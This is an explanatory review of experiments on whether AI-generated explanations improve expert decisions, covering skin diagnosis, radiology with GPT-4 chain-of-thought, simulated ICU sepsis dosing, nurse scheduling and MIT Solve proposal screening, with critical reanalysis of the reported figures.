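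Specialists might get more from explanations than general practitioners do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that explains its diagnoses in terms specific to dermatology. Dermatologists became more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than one without explanations. According to Xu and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in accuracy. If so, the added trust would count as apparent acceptance.

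*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a later experiment with such explanations, did find a gain. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when they also had an explanation. These figures give equal weight to catching melanomas and clearing harmless moles. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. A gain of 2.8 points matters in cancer diagnosis, but one that small could come from catching more of the AI's errors or just from following the AI more often.

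### Confidence that matches accuracy

One apparent benefit of the written explanations in the skin experiment was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 among doctors who read the explanations, compared with 0.08 among doctors working without AI. On cases the AI got wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with the written explanations than with the other displays. This could matter a good deal in practice, because a doctor who recognizes when she may be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist.

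Xu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.010 for that correlation, which fits a sample of about 26, so each data point is presumably one doctor rather than one diagnosis. If so, the correlation shows only that doctors who were more confident overall were also more accurate overall. It doesn't show whether a doctor could tell which of her own 12 answers were wrong.

Doctors' average confidence rose by 3.5 points with written explanations, 2.8 with heat maps, and 1.8 with the bare prediction, though the last change was not significant. The differences are tiny, but written explanations raised confidence most and accuracy least, so confidence alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a display.

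### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that written explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" in physicians.

The preprint's evidence on this point is thin. Among doctors given written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the AI went first. Adjusting for differences between the doctors reduced the gap to 12 points, with an interval from 4 points lower to 29 points higher. Among doctors given only the prediction, the order made almost no difference. This pattern fits the idea that written reasons are what anchors people, but it could also be chance, and it relies on the same doubtful measure of deference.

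Across all doctors, the order had no detectable effect on final accuracy. Those who saw the AI's answer at the outset did much better in the first round, as one would expect, but the others caught up once they had seen it too. The final difference was two points, which was not significant.

Some evidence also supports the opposite policy. Spitzer and colleagues, who ran the radiology experiment, cite earlier research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect if they came later. An early suggestion can bring to mind a disease the doctor would not have considered, but it can also keep her from considering others.

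Asking for the doctor's view first is still useful in practice because it leaves a record of what she thought before the AI influenced her.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 US radiologists who averaged almost 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, for 2,020 assessments in all. The cases came from the Image Challenge, a public quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had one or two scans and a clinical description of about 55 words. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a menu.

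Twenty-four of the radiologists worked without AI. The rest received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also reads images, in one of three formats. Of these, 24 saw a short answer, 30 saw a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and 23 saw a chain-of-thought explanation, in which the model reasoned step by step to a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues left all the model's mistakes in the advice.

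The paper describes the short answers as diagnoses without explanation, but they averaged 63 words and could include a brief rationale. The comparison is therefore closer to a few reasons versus many. The lists also included a sentence or two of reasons for or against each disease.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from the AI were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Short answers raised accuracy by 5.0 points and lists by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. The step-by-step group also scored 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than the list group.

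The radiologists did not notice the difference and rated all three formats about equally helpful. A hospital that asked its doctors which format to use would have had no reason to avoid the lists.

Spitzer and colleagues also recorded how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, according to whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right. When the model gave a list of diseases, they compared the radiologists' diagnosis with the first disease listed.

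| Model's diagnosis | Model's explanation | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diseases gave it as their own diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% in the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors take the five diseases for a complete set of possibilities and stop thinking of others. Doctors learn to draw up such lists to avoid fixing on one idea too early, but a ready-made list may have the opposite effect.

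Some of this agreement may not be due to persuasion. The radiologists gave only one diagnosis per case, after seeing the advice, so those who would have made the same mistake without it also count as following it. The model also got different cases wrong in different formats. If the wrong lists tended to name a common disease instead of a related rare one, many radiologists might have picked the common disease on their own.

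Radiologists' decisions depended much more on whether the diagnosis was correct than on whether the explanation was. In the step-by-step group, they followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained an error. They may have recognized the diagnosis as correct and not minded how the model reached it. That would be a sensible way to make a good decision, but it would mean they were not responding to the quality of the reasoning.

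### Where the seven points came from

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether the model is right. Their results support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the lists, but mostly not when it is compared with the short answers, and the joint-accuracy formula shows why. The published percentages and group sizes are enough to calculate how many pieces of advice the radiologists in each group followed.

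| | Short answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model got right | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right diagnoses followed | 320 of 360 (88.9%) | 340 of 368 (92.4%) |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 34 of 120 (28.3%) | 28 of 92 (30.4%) |
| Share of all assessments in which radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 66.7% | 73.9% |

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those shown short answers. They followed a slightly larger share of both right and wrong diagnoses. Both groups followed right diagnoses far more often than wrong ones, by about 61 percentage points with short answers and 62 with full reasoning.

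The two groups differ by 7.2 points in the bottom row of the table, which is the step-by-step group's entire lead. Cases the model got wrong must have contributed about equally to both groups' scores, so the lead came from cases in which the model was right and the radiologist agreed.

Part of the gain came from the model's answers rather than from how doctors responded to its explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% when it gave short answers and 65% when it made lists, counting only the first item. If radiologists had followed correct step-by-step diagnoses only as often as correct short ones, they would still have gained 4.4 of the 7.2 points on these cases, because the model gave one more correct diagnosis. The model's share may be slightly smaller, since a few radiologists might have diagnosed that extra case correctly even if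 the model had got it wrong.

In one case, the format of GPT-4's answer changed its diagnosis as well as its reasons. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years developed pain and inflammation in it. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. She had a melanoma that began inside the eye. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4 diagnosed melanoma of the eye that had spread, and took the long blindness as a sign that the disease had started there. When it listed possible diagnoses instead, it put metastatic carcinoma first and left out melanoma. A radiologist given the list therefore had a worse diagnosis to work from than one given the step-by-step reasoning.

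Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone still outperformed every group of radiologists. The step-by-step group rejected 28 right diagnoses and 64 wrong ones, so they must have found the right answer in fewer than 28 of those 64 cases, or they would have at least matched the model. The short-answer group rejected 40 right diagnoses and 86 wrong ones, so they must have found the right answer in fewer than 40 of the 86. The results also imply that unaided radiologists were right between 62% and 68% of the time.

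### Attempts to separate the reasons from the answers

To try to allow for differences in the model's accuracy between formats, Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases in which the model got both the diagnosis and the explanation right in every format, or both wrong in every format. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Radiologists who saw it scored 94.0%, compared with 89.6% for those shown short answers, 95.8% for those shown lists and 77.6% for those without AI.

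These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, so a real advantage could easily have gone undetected. With scores that high, the model must have been right on nearly all of them. The comparison therefore removes the difference in the model's accuracy, but it leaves almost no wrong advice to reject, so it can't show whether reasons help doctors catch errors. The lists did as well as anything else on these cases, which makes sense if their main danger is that doctors follow them when they are wrong.

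Step-by-step reasoning did better under a different adjustment. In a regression that used all the cases and accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, it still beat the short answers (p = 0.016). The model's greater accuracy therefore does not explain the whole effect.

When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, the lead of step-by-step reasoning over short answers shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5. This result is hard to interpret because step-by-step reasoning is naturally long, so adjusting for length may remove part of what makes it work.

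After adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills, the researchers describe the lead of step-by-step explanations over short answers as only marginally significant. They put this lead at 7.0 points, but the same paragraph also gives that figure as a comparison with the group that had no AI. The figure looks more like the short-answer group's lead over unaided radiologists. If so, the step-by-step result is more robust than their text suggests.

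### Why the two experiments disagree

Chance could explain part of the disagreement. Doctors did 8.1 points worse with written reasons than with a bare prediction in the skin experiment, and 7.2 points better with written reasons than with a short answer in the radiology experiment. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, so a true benefit of two or three points would be compatible with both results.

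The doctors' skill probably explains more. The radiologists were doing their usual work of reading scans, and were right well over half the time without help. The primary care doctors were diagnosing from photographs outside their specialty, and most of them got the diagnosis wrong. A reason helps a doctor reject a diagnosis only if she knows enough to see what is wrong with it. For example, a doctor who can't tell pityriasis rosea from eczema can't use a bullet point about the shape of the patches to check the answer.

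The radiology cases also contained more information to reason from than the skin cases. Each radiology case included symptoms, history and scan findings, which a chain of reasoning could connect. In the melanoma case, for example, a radiologist could confirm the long-standing blindness from the description and judge for herself whether it pointed to the eye. The skin cases consisted of a photograph alone, so GPT-4V could only describe what the doctor was already looking at.

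The source of the reasons also matters. The radiologists read reasoning that the model produced while reaching its own diagnosis, though Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such text often fails to reflect how a model reached its answer. The primary care doctors read a justification written by a different model, GPT-4V, which had to defend the label it was given even if that label was wrong. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions may have produced an overly confident tone. Doctors are right to give such text little weight if they sense that it would sound the same whatever the diagnosis.

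The two experiments also compared written reasons against different baselines. In the skin experiment, the prediction without reasons came with a confidence score, which may help a doctor more than a paragraph of justification because it can indicate when the AI is likely to be wrong. In the radiology experiment, the short answers often came with a brief rationale. The before-and-after results for skin disease also come from doctors who had already committed to a diagnosis and so may have needed more persuading, while the radiologists answered only once, with the advice in front of them.

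Both experiments used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes and write better explanations, so the measured rates won't carry over to them directly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists may become more suitable as accuracy improves. That is plausible because the first item will be wrong less often, but doctors may also be less prepared for the errors that remain.

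### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

Most importantly, every doctor should see the same diagnosis for a given case, and only the reasons should differ. Xu and colleagues did this by showing a single network's predictions with all four displays. Spitzer and colleagues tested doctors who were skilled enough to be misled and to recover. An experiment could combine the two by giving radiologists one fixed set of diagnoses with different explanations, and that alone would settle much of the disagreement.

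The study would also need a text that is as long and fluent as a real explanation but contains no useful reasons, such as a restatement of the case. If doctors did equally well with that text, they would be responding to length or polish. Some right diagnoses should come with flawed reasoning, and some wrong ones with reasoning that is sound up to the last step, so that researchers can see whether doctors notice the errors. A confidence score should appear either in every group or in none.

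Some of the doctors should record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others should see the AI's answer immediately. The researchers could then tell whether the AI changed a doctor's mind or the doctor already agreed with it. They could also test whether written reasons do more harm when doctors read them before making their own diagnosis.

Above all, the doctors would have to see many more of the AI's mistakes. In the radiology experiment, the step-by-step group made 92 assessments of wrong diagnoses, but these covered only four cases, so one unusual case could have shifted the result considerably. Researchers would need about 290 such assessments in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in how often doctors follow wrong advice. That figure assumes every assessment is independent. In practice they would need more, because the same doctor tends to make similar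 decisions and some errors mislead nearly everyone.

Doctors' responses to wrong advice are harder to study when the AI is more accurate. If it is wrong in one case out of 20, a group of 25 doctors must each work through about 230 cases to produce 290 assessments of wrong advice. Researchers can add errors so that doctors need to review fewer cases, but doctors may then learn to trust the AI less than it would deserve in the clinic.

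## Intensive care doctors and nurse schedulers: valued reasons, unchanged decisions

To study how doctors handle bad advice, a team at Imperial College London wrote some and gave it to doctors in a simulated intensive care unit. The doctors treated a mannequin for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Serious over- or underdosing of either can be fatal. Between those extremes, nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient, and doctors with identical information prescribe very different amounts. The researchers therefore had no correct answers to score against, as they would have had for a diagnosis. They could only separate advice that most specialists would tolerate from advice that most would consider dangerous.

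*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of 38 intensive care doctors. Each doctor saw six simulated patients, four with safe AI advice and two with unsafe advice. The doctors examined a mannequin, read the chart and the monitor, and prescribed. A screen by the bed then showed the AI's recommended doses with explanations, and the doctors could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyzes where 19 of these doctors looked, since the tracking glasses did not work for the other half. The two papers describe the same experiment, so neither confirms the other.

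The experiment used no actual AI. The researchers wrote both the recommendations and the explanations, though they told the doctors that the system had done well on past patients' records. The experiment can show how doctors treat explanations and dangerous advice, but not whether a system that doses better than doctors could explain its recommendations to them.

### Four explanations for every dose

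The explanations imitated those that real dosing systems can produce. Such systems use reinforcement learning, which here means estimating from past patients' records which treatments led to the best outcomes. The screen showed four explanations at once:

- a sentence on how much better the system rated its recommended dose than the alternatives;
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death;
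- the five pieces of patient data that counted most toward the recommendation;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system during training.

If explanations help doctors catch errors, doctors ought to look harder at them when the advice is unsafe.

The doctors would have stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%) and 44 of the 152 safe ones (29%). The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. The 29% for safe advice leaves out these requests, although doctors made them after 36% of safe recommendations. In one of the two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave way and allowed an unsafe dose.

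The AI could still influence doctors who would have stopped it. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe recommended doses were extreme, so giving the advice even a little weight could change the dose a lot.

Doctors do not seem to have recognized the unsafe advice from the explanations. Their eyes fixed on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The explanations drew about 94 and 75 of these fixations, a difference that was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. But if 94 and 75 are averages for each explanation, the four together drew about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The researchers also calculated that they had too few doctors to detect such a difference,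 so the result is weak evidence that doctors ignored the explanations.

The doctors also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had just assessed the patient and chosen a dose, so they probably recognized an extreme recommendation without needing to investigate it. Less obvious errors would test the explanations better.

The explanations also gave the doctors little chance to tell good advice from bad, because the explanations for each patient were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. At most, a careful reader might have noticed that the explanations didn't fit the dose well.

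Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at each explanation. They rated the past cases only 1.4 but looked at them more, relative to their size on the screen, than at any other explanation, perhaps only because they contained more text. The number of fixations also had no clear relation to how far the AI moved a doctor's doses, whether the advice was safe or unsafe.

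### The same advice with and without reasons

Every doctor in the simulation saw an explanation with every recommendation, so there was no comparison without explanations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by the same team that included one. In it, 86 intensive care doctors each reviewed 16 computer-based patient cases. The AI's doses came from the AI Clinician, a real sepsis system that sorts patients into groups and picks the doses with the best estimated survival for each group. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a ranking of the patient data behind them.

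The AI's recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 milliliters an hour from those chosen without advice, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. The doctors rated the explanations about two out of five for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

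Some doctors said that the patient data in the ranking made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox here. An AI may outperform doctors by finding patterns they don't notice, but doctors may then find an explanation based on those patterns implausible. Designers could offer a more familiar explanation instead, but they would risk persuading doctors with reasons that had little to do with the AI's recommendation.

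The doctors may also have been right to hold back. Evidence for dosing systems comes mostly from past records, which can't show what would have happened to the same patients on other doses. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* therefore recommends treating most of these systems' output as "hypothesis-generating rather than prescriptive."

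An independent American team found a similar gap between ratings and decisions. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they used it. A chart of the most influential patient data raised the AI's rated usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and clinicians said the AI increased their confidence more when they had the chart. Yet they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with or without an explanation. When they saw no advice, their choice matched the AI's 33% of the time. Each figure comes from only 24 decisions, too few to rule out a sizable effect.

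The clinicians' spoken comments show how a steady average, or a simple count of agreement, can hide changed decisions. A chart ranking several treatments persuaded one clinician to give fluids instead of a vasopressor, as the AI advised. Another went against the AI because its explanation cited a low level of a waste product in the blood, and the clinician could not see why that would favor fluids. Half of the clinicians adapted the advice, for example by starting the recommended vasopressor but adding some fluid.

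Nobody seems to have repeated the Imperial simulation. The closest later work is a larger experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026), which gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on six difficult decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice, so in at least 24% of decisions they departed from it and chose the optimal treatment. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time. The researchers think that even weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider the case, which would mean that advice can improve a decision even when physicians don't agree with it.

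### Nurse schedulers

Ward managers who plan nurses' shifts also praised explanations that had no detectable effect on their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, an October 2026 preprint, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested a scheduling tool on 12 shift planners and four nurses at a hospital. The tool suggested changes to a plan for a ward of 22 fictitious nurses, such as giving one of them a day off. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with them, in random order. The explanations were very short, such as "reduction of overstaffing." Hand-written rules produced the suggestions using forecasts of staffing needs, so this study did not test a superhuman planner either.

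| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, out of seven | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Perceived explainability, questionnaire score | 5.25 | 5.28 |
| Trust, questionnaire score | 5.35 | 5.32 |
| Median share of viewing time on the suggestions | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share of viewing time on the shift plan | 71.2% | 63.5% |

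Only the changes in viewing time were significant. In interviews, 11 participants called the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. A few had not noticed the explanations.

Rollwagen and colleagues also report a strong correlation (*r* = .71) between trust and perceived explainability. Adding explanations changed neither score, so the correlation is weak evidence that explanations build trust. Participants who liked the tool may have rated it highly on everything. The correlation also seems to pool the five sets of questionnaires that each participant filled in, because the paper marks correlations as weak as .27 as significant, which they could be with about 80 sets of answers but not with 16. Three of the five sets were about staffing forecasts, not suggestions.

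With 16 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects on acceptance. If a participant's two acceptance scores correlate at about 0.5, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of roughly 1.2 suggestions out of six. A hospital might well care about a smaller change. Rollwagen and colleagues also did not score the suggestions as good or bad, so the study could not detect whether participants chose better among them while accepting the same number.

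The researchers suspect that the explanations worked as placebos, reassuring participants just by being there and leading them to check the plan less themselves. The shift in viewing time fits this, but it could also have happened because there was more text to read beside the suggestions. A placebo should also have raised trust, confidence or acceptance, and none of these changed. Some participants may instead have used the explanations to see quickly what a suggestion was for, and then decided as they would have anyway.

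### What experts say, where they look and what they decide

A questionnaire can't show that an explanation improved a decision, because the respondent doesn't know what she would have decided without the explanation. She can report that it was clear, that it matched her own view or that she liked having it, but any of these could be true even if the explanation had no effect on her decision or led her to accept a mistake.

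Self-reports can also mislead in the other direction. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a "perception-behavior gap" in which clinicians say they are skeptical of AI advice but rely on it anyway. It cites a radiography study in which the form of the explanation changed how readily radiologists followed the AI, mostly without their awareness.

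Workplace evidence based on satisfaction has the same weakness. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) followed 156 nurses at a Taiwanese hospital that introduced an AI scheduler with explanations. Nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied (*r* = .456). But the scheduler also cut planning time from 32 hours a month to six and spread night shifts more fairly, and no group used it without explanations. Nurses who liked their new schedules may also have been more inclined to explore the tool.

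Experts' opinions are more useful for finding faults. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians who reviewed designs for a ventilator tool rejected an explanation that reduced the AI to simple rules. They warned that it would give users "false security" about a system that the rules only approximated, a problem that a high rating for clarity could have hidden.

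Eye-tracking shows whether people looked at an explanation, but not whether they understood it. For example, Rollwagen and colleagues showed planners staffing forecasts with shaded bands that were wider when the forecast was more uncertain. Many planners mistakenly looked for the day when the band was highest instead of widest, even after reading a note on how to interpret the bands. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people also look more carefully at explanations that surprise them, so an average can hide the few cases in which an explanation mattered.

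Studies, including experiments on diagnosis, should therefore record all three while varying only the explanation. If experts praise an explanation but barely look at it, they may just find its presence reassuring. If they study it closely and still follow bad advice as often as good, it interests them but does not help them judge the advice.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and gave them AI advice that was wrong in six of 24 cases. Half of the participants could open a card telling them which part of the image to check and what to look for. When the advice was wrong, this group's gaze moved between the advice and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 in the other group.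 They also rejected wrong advice more often, 56.5% of the time against 51.2%, a difference of only about nine decisions out of 168. The researchers do not treat this as evidence of better diagnosis. The card changed how people checked the AI, probably because it sent them to evidence they could examine for themselves, but a sepsis doctor has no comparable image that shows whether a dose is right.

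### Reasons that leave the decision unchanged

Supporters of explanations can reply that experts also want reasons so that they can learn and answer for their decisions, and neither requires the decision to change. Clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues thought that explanations could prompt safety checks, and a senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink. If a doctor rechecks a dose and keeps it, the dosing records would show no effect from the explanation.

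Some of the planners expected explanations to help less experienced colleagues most, and 12 of the 16 participants in that study already planned shifts for a living. A beginner could learn why a ward is overstaffed from an explanation that contains nothing new to an experienced planner.

These benefits are plausible, but neither the simulation nor the scheduling study measured them. Researchers would have to test learning by letting beginners use the system with or without explanations and later comparing how well they decide alone, much as the chess researchers gave grandmasters new puzzles. They could test accountability by asking an independent reviewer to find the bad decisions using the recorded explanations. The explanations in the Imperial simulation would have helped such a reviewer little, because a doctor could have cited the same four for a safe dose or a dangerous one.

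## Innovation judges persuaded by written rationales

Written reasons changed decisions in a competition run by MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program that connects social entrepreneurs with funding. Screeners reject about half the applications before outside judges read the rest. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could help with this first step. They drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 submitted to a 2024 challenge on health equity and had 228 people decide which should advance.

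Of the 228 people whom Wright (2026) calls experienced evaluators in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only 72 were experts. These were 20 MIT Solve staff and 52 MIT Solve reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were students and recent graduates, mostly business undergraduates who took part for course credit.

A proposal had to meet five criteria. Three were fairly objective. The proposal had to be at the prototype stage or later, address the challenge question and use technology. The other two were subjective. The application had to be complete, appropriate and intelligible, and it had to be good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. MIT Solve's regular screeners said they judged these two by opinion or gut instinct.

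GPT-4 assessed every proposal on each criterion, guided by examples of MIT Solve's past decisions. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, pass-or-fail recommendations on each criterion, and the same recommendations with a rationale of around 200 words. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal.

| | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
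|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Decisions matching the AI's | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Matching when the AI said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Matching when the AI said reject on objective grounds | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Matching when the AI said reject on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Screeners without AI never saw its recommendations, so their figures show how often they agreed with the AI by coincidence. Most of the AI's influence came from the recommendation alone. Adding a rationale raised overall agreement by only two points, but it raised agreement on subjective rejections by about 12 points (*p* = 0.006). The pass rates imply that these rejections covered roughly 17 proposals, so a few unusual ones could have strongly affected the result, although the difference held when Lane and colleagues adjusted for individual proposals and screeners.

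Experts followed the AI's rejections about as readily as the students did, although with only 72 experts, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### Whether the screeners chose better

A 2026 revision of the researchers' paper compared the screeners' decisions with the verdicts of four human experts. Wright and Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that recommendations alone brought screeners' decisions closer to the experts', while recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read rationales let through fewer weak proposals but rejected substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced. Neither account gives the number.

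The results differ slightly between versions of the paper. In the version with the figures above, which used ratings by outside judges, screeners given bare recommendations chose better proposals than screeners given recommendations with rationales or no AI help. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), screeners with either kind of AI help did better than those with none. So it is unclear whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice, but adding a rationale did not improve on the bare recommendation in any version.

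The rationales made screeners more willing to reject proposals. Screeners who saw them rejected about five more proposals in every 100 than screeners who saw bare recommendations. If agreement with the panel stayed the same, about half of these extra rejections must have been mistakes by the panel's standard, and if agreement fell, more than half were.

Part of the harm may come from the AI's strictness. Lane and colleagues had it pass a proposal only if it gave at least 75% confidence on every criterion, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. It passed just 20 of the 48 proposals. A more lenient AI would have given screeners fewer mistaken rejections to follow.

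The benchmark is also open to question because it measures whether a screener agrees with four experts, not whether the proposals she passed later succeeded. Experts can undervalue an unconventional idea, and a screener who rejected it for the same reason would count as correct. Okoone reports that the researchers cite Xerox, which had many technical experts, as having made a costly rejection when it ended early work on Ethernet.

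Following the proposals for several years would help but not settle the question, because applicants selected by MIT Solve receive $10,000, nine months of support and access to further funding, and may do better than rejected applicants for that reason. A fair test would have to advance some rejected proposals at random and give them the same support. The experiment shows that rationales moved screeners away from a panel's judgment, and that judgment is a reasonable but limited measure of quality.

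### Taking fluent reasons for sound ones

The researchers think people treat fluent, coherent text as a sign of sound reasoning. A screener reads a well-written case against a proposal, feels she understands what is wrong with it, and stops checking the proposal herself. Wright quotes a passage from the revised paper stating that narratives work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification."

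In the conference version, Lane and colleagues report that agreement with the AI depended on how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across the five criteria. This fits their account, but the case against a proposal with serious faults will also tend to be persuasive and consistent, so screeners may have been responding to the faults themselves.

The contrast between objective and subjective rejections is better evidence. A screener can look up whether a venture has a prototype, but she has no comparable way to confirm that an application isn't worth a reviewer's time. The rationale had its effect on the subjective rejections, which she couldn't check. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when people can check them, as the radiologists could with step-by-step reasoning.

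A further explanation for why rationales worked best on rejections, reported by Okoone, is that people give negative information more weight than positive. That may be true, but the rationales also had much more room to change minds about rejections, because unaided screeners already agreed with 78% of the AI's passes and only 38% of its rejections.

Lane and colleagues used mouse clicks to measure how closely screeners examined a proposal, and these data give less support to the idea that rationales stopped people from checking. If rationales had this effect, clicks should have differed clearly between conditions, but the difference was only marginal (*p* = 0.090). When the AI rejected a proposal on subjective grounds without giving a rationale, the screeners who clicked more were also *more* likely to agree with it, so closer inspection did not generally lead them to overrule the AI.

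For objective rejections with a rationale, the pattern reversed, and screeners who clicked more overruled the AI more often. Lane and colleagues suggest these screeners were looking for grounds to disagree. Because screeners chose how much to click, the data can't show whether inspection changed their minds or people who already disagreed inspected more.

Time pressure could explain the effect more simply. Most people need nearly a minute to read 200 words, and screeners spent no longer on proposals that came with rationales. A screener who read the rationale therefore had less time for the proposal, even if the rationale's prose did not impress her. Repeating the experiment without a time limit would help show how much of the effect comes from persuasion.

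### Making the reasons more persuasive

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, directly varied how persuasive an LLM's explanations were. The 320 participants were recruited online and were not domain experts. They used a short table of facts to predict whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a class. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same predictions and was right between 67% and 76% of the time.

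Some participants saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length. Each participant made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. Participants followed the AI most when its explanations were neutral, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that reliance would increase with persuasiveness. Only the neutral group followed the AI significantly more than the group that saw no explanation, and reliance tapered off when the explanations were extremely persuasive.

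Every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. But explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so participants who read them became worse at telling the two apart. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result for overall reliance.

The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, both for and against the explanations. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people five percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. In 100 decisions they gain 3.5 correct answers and lose 1.5, so accuracy rises by two points. With 80 people per kind of explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a change that small. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as reliance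 on right ones.

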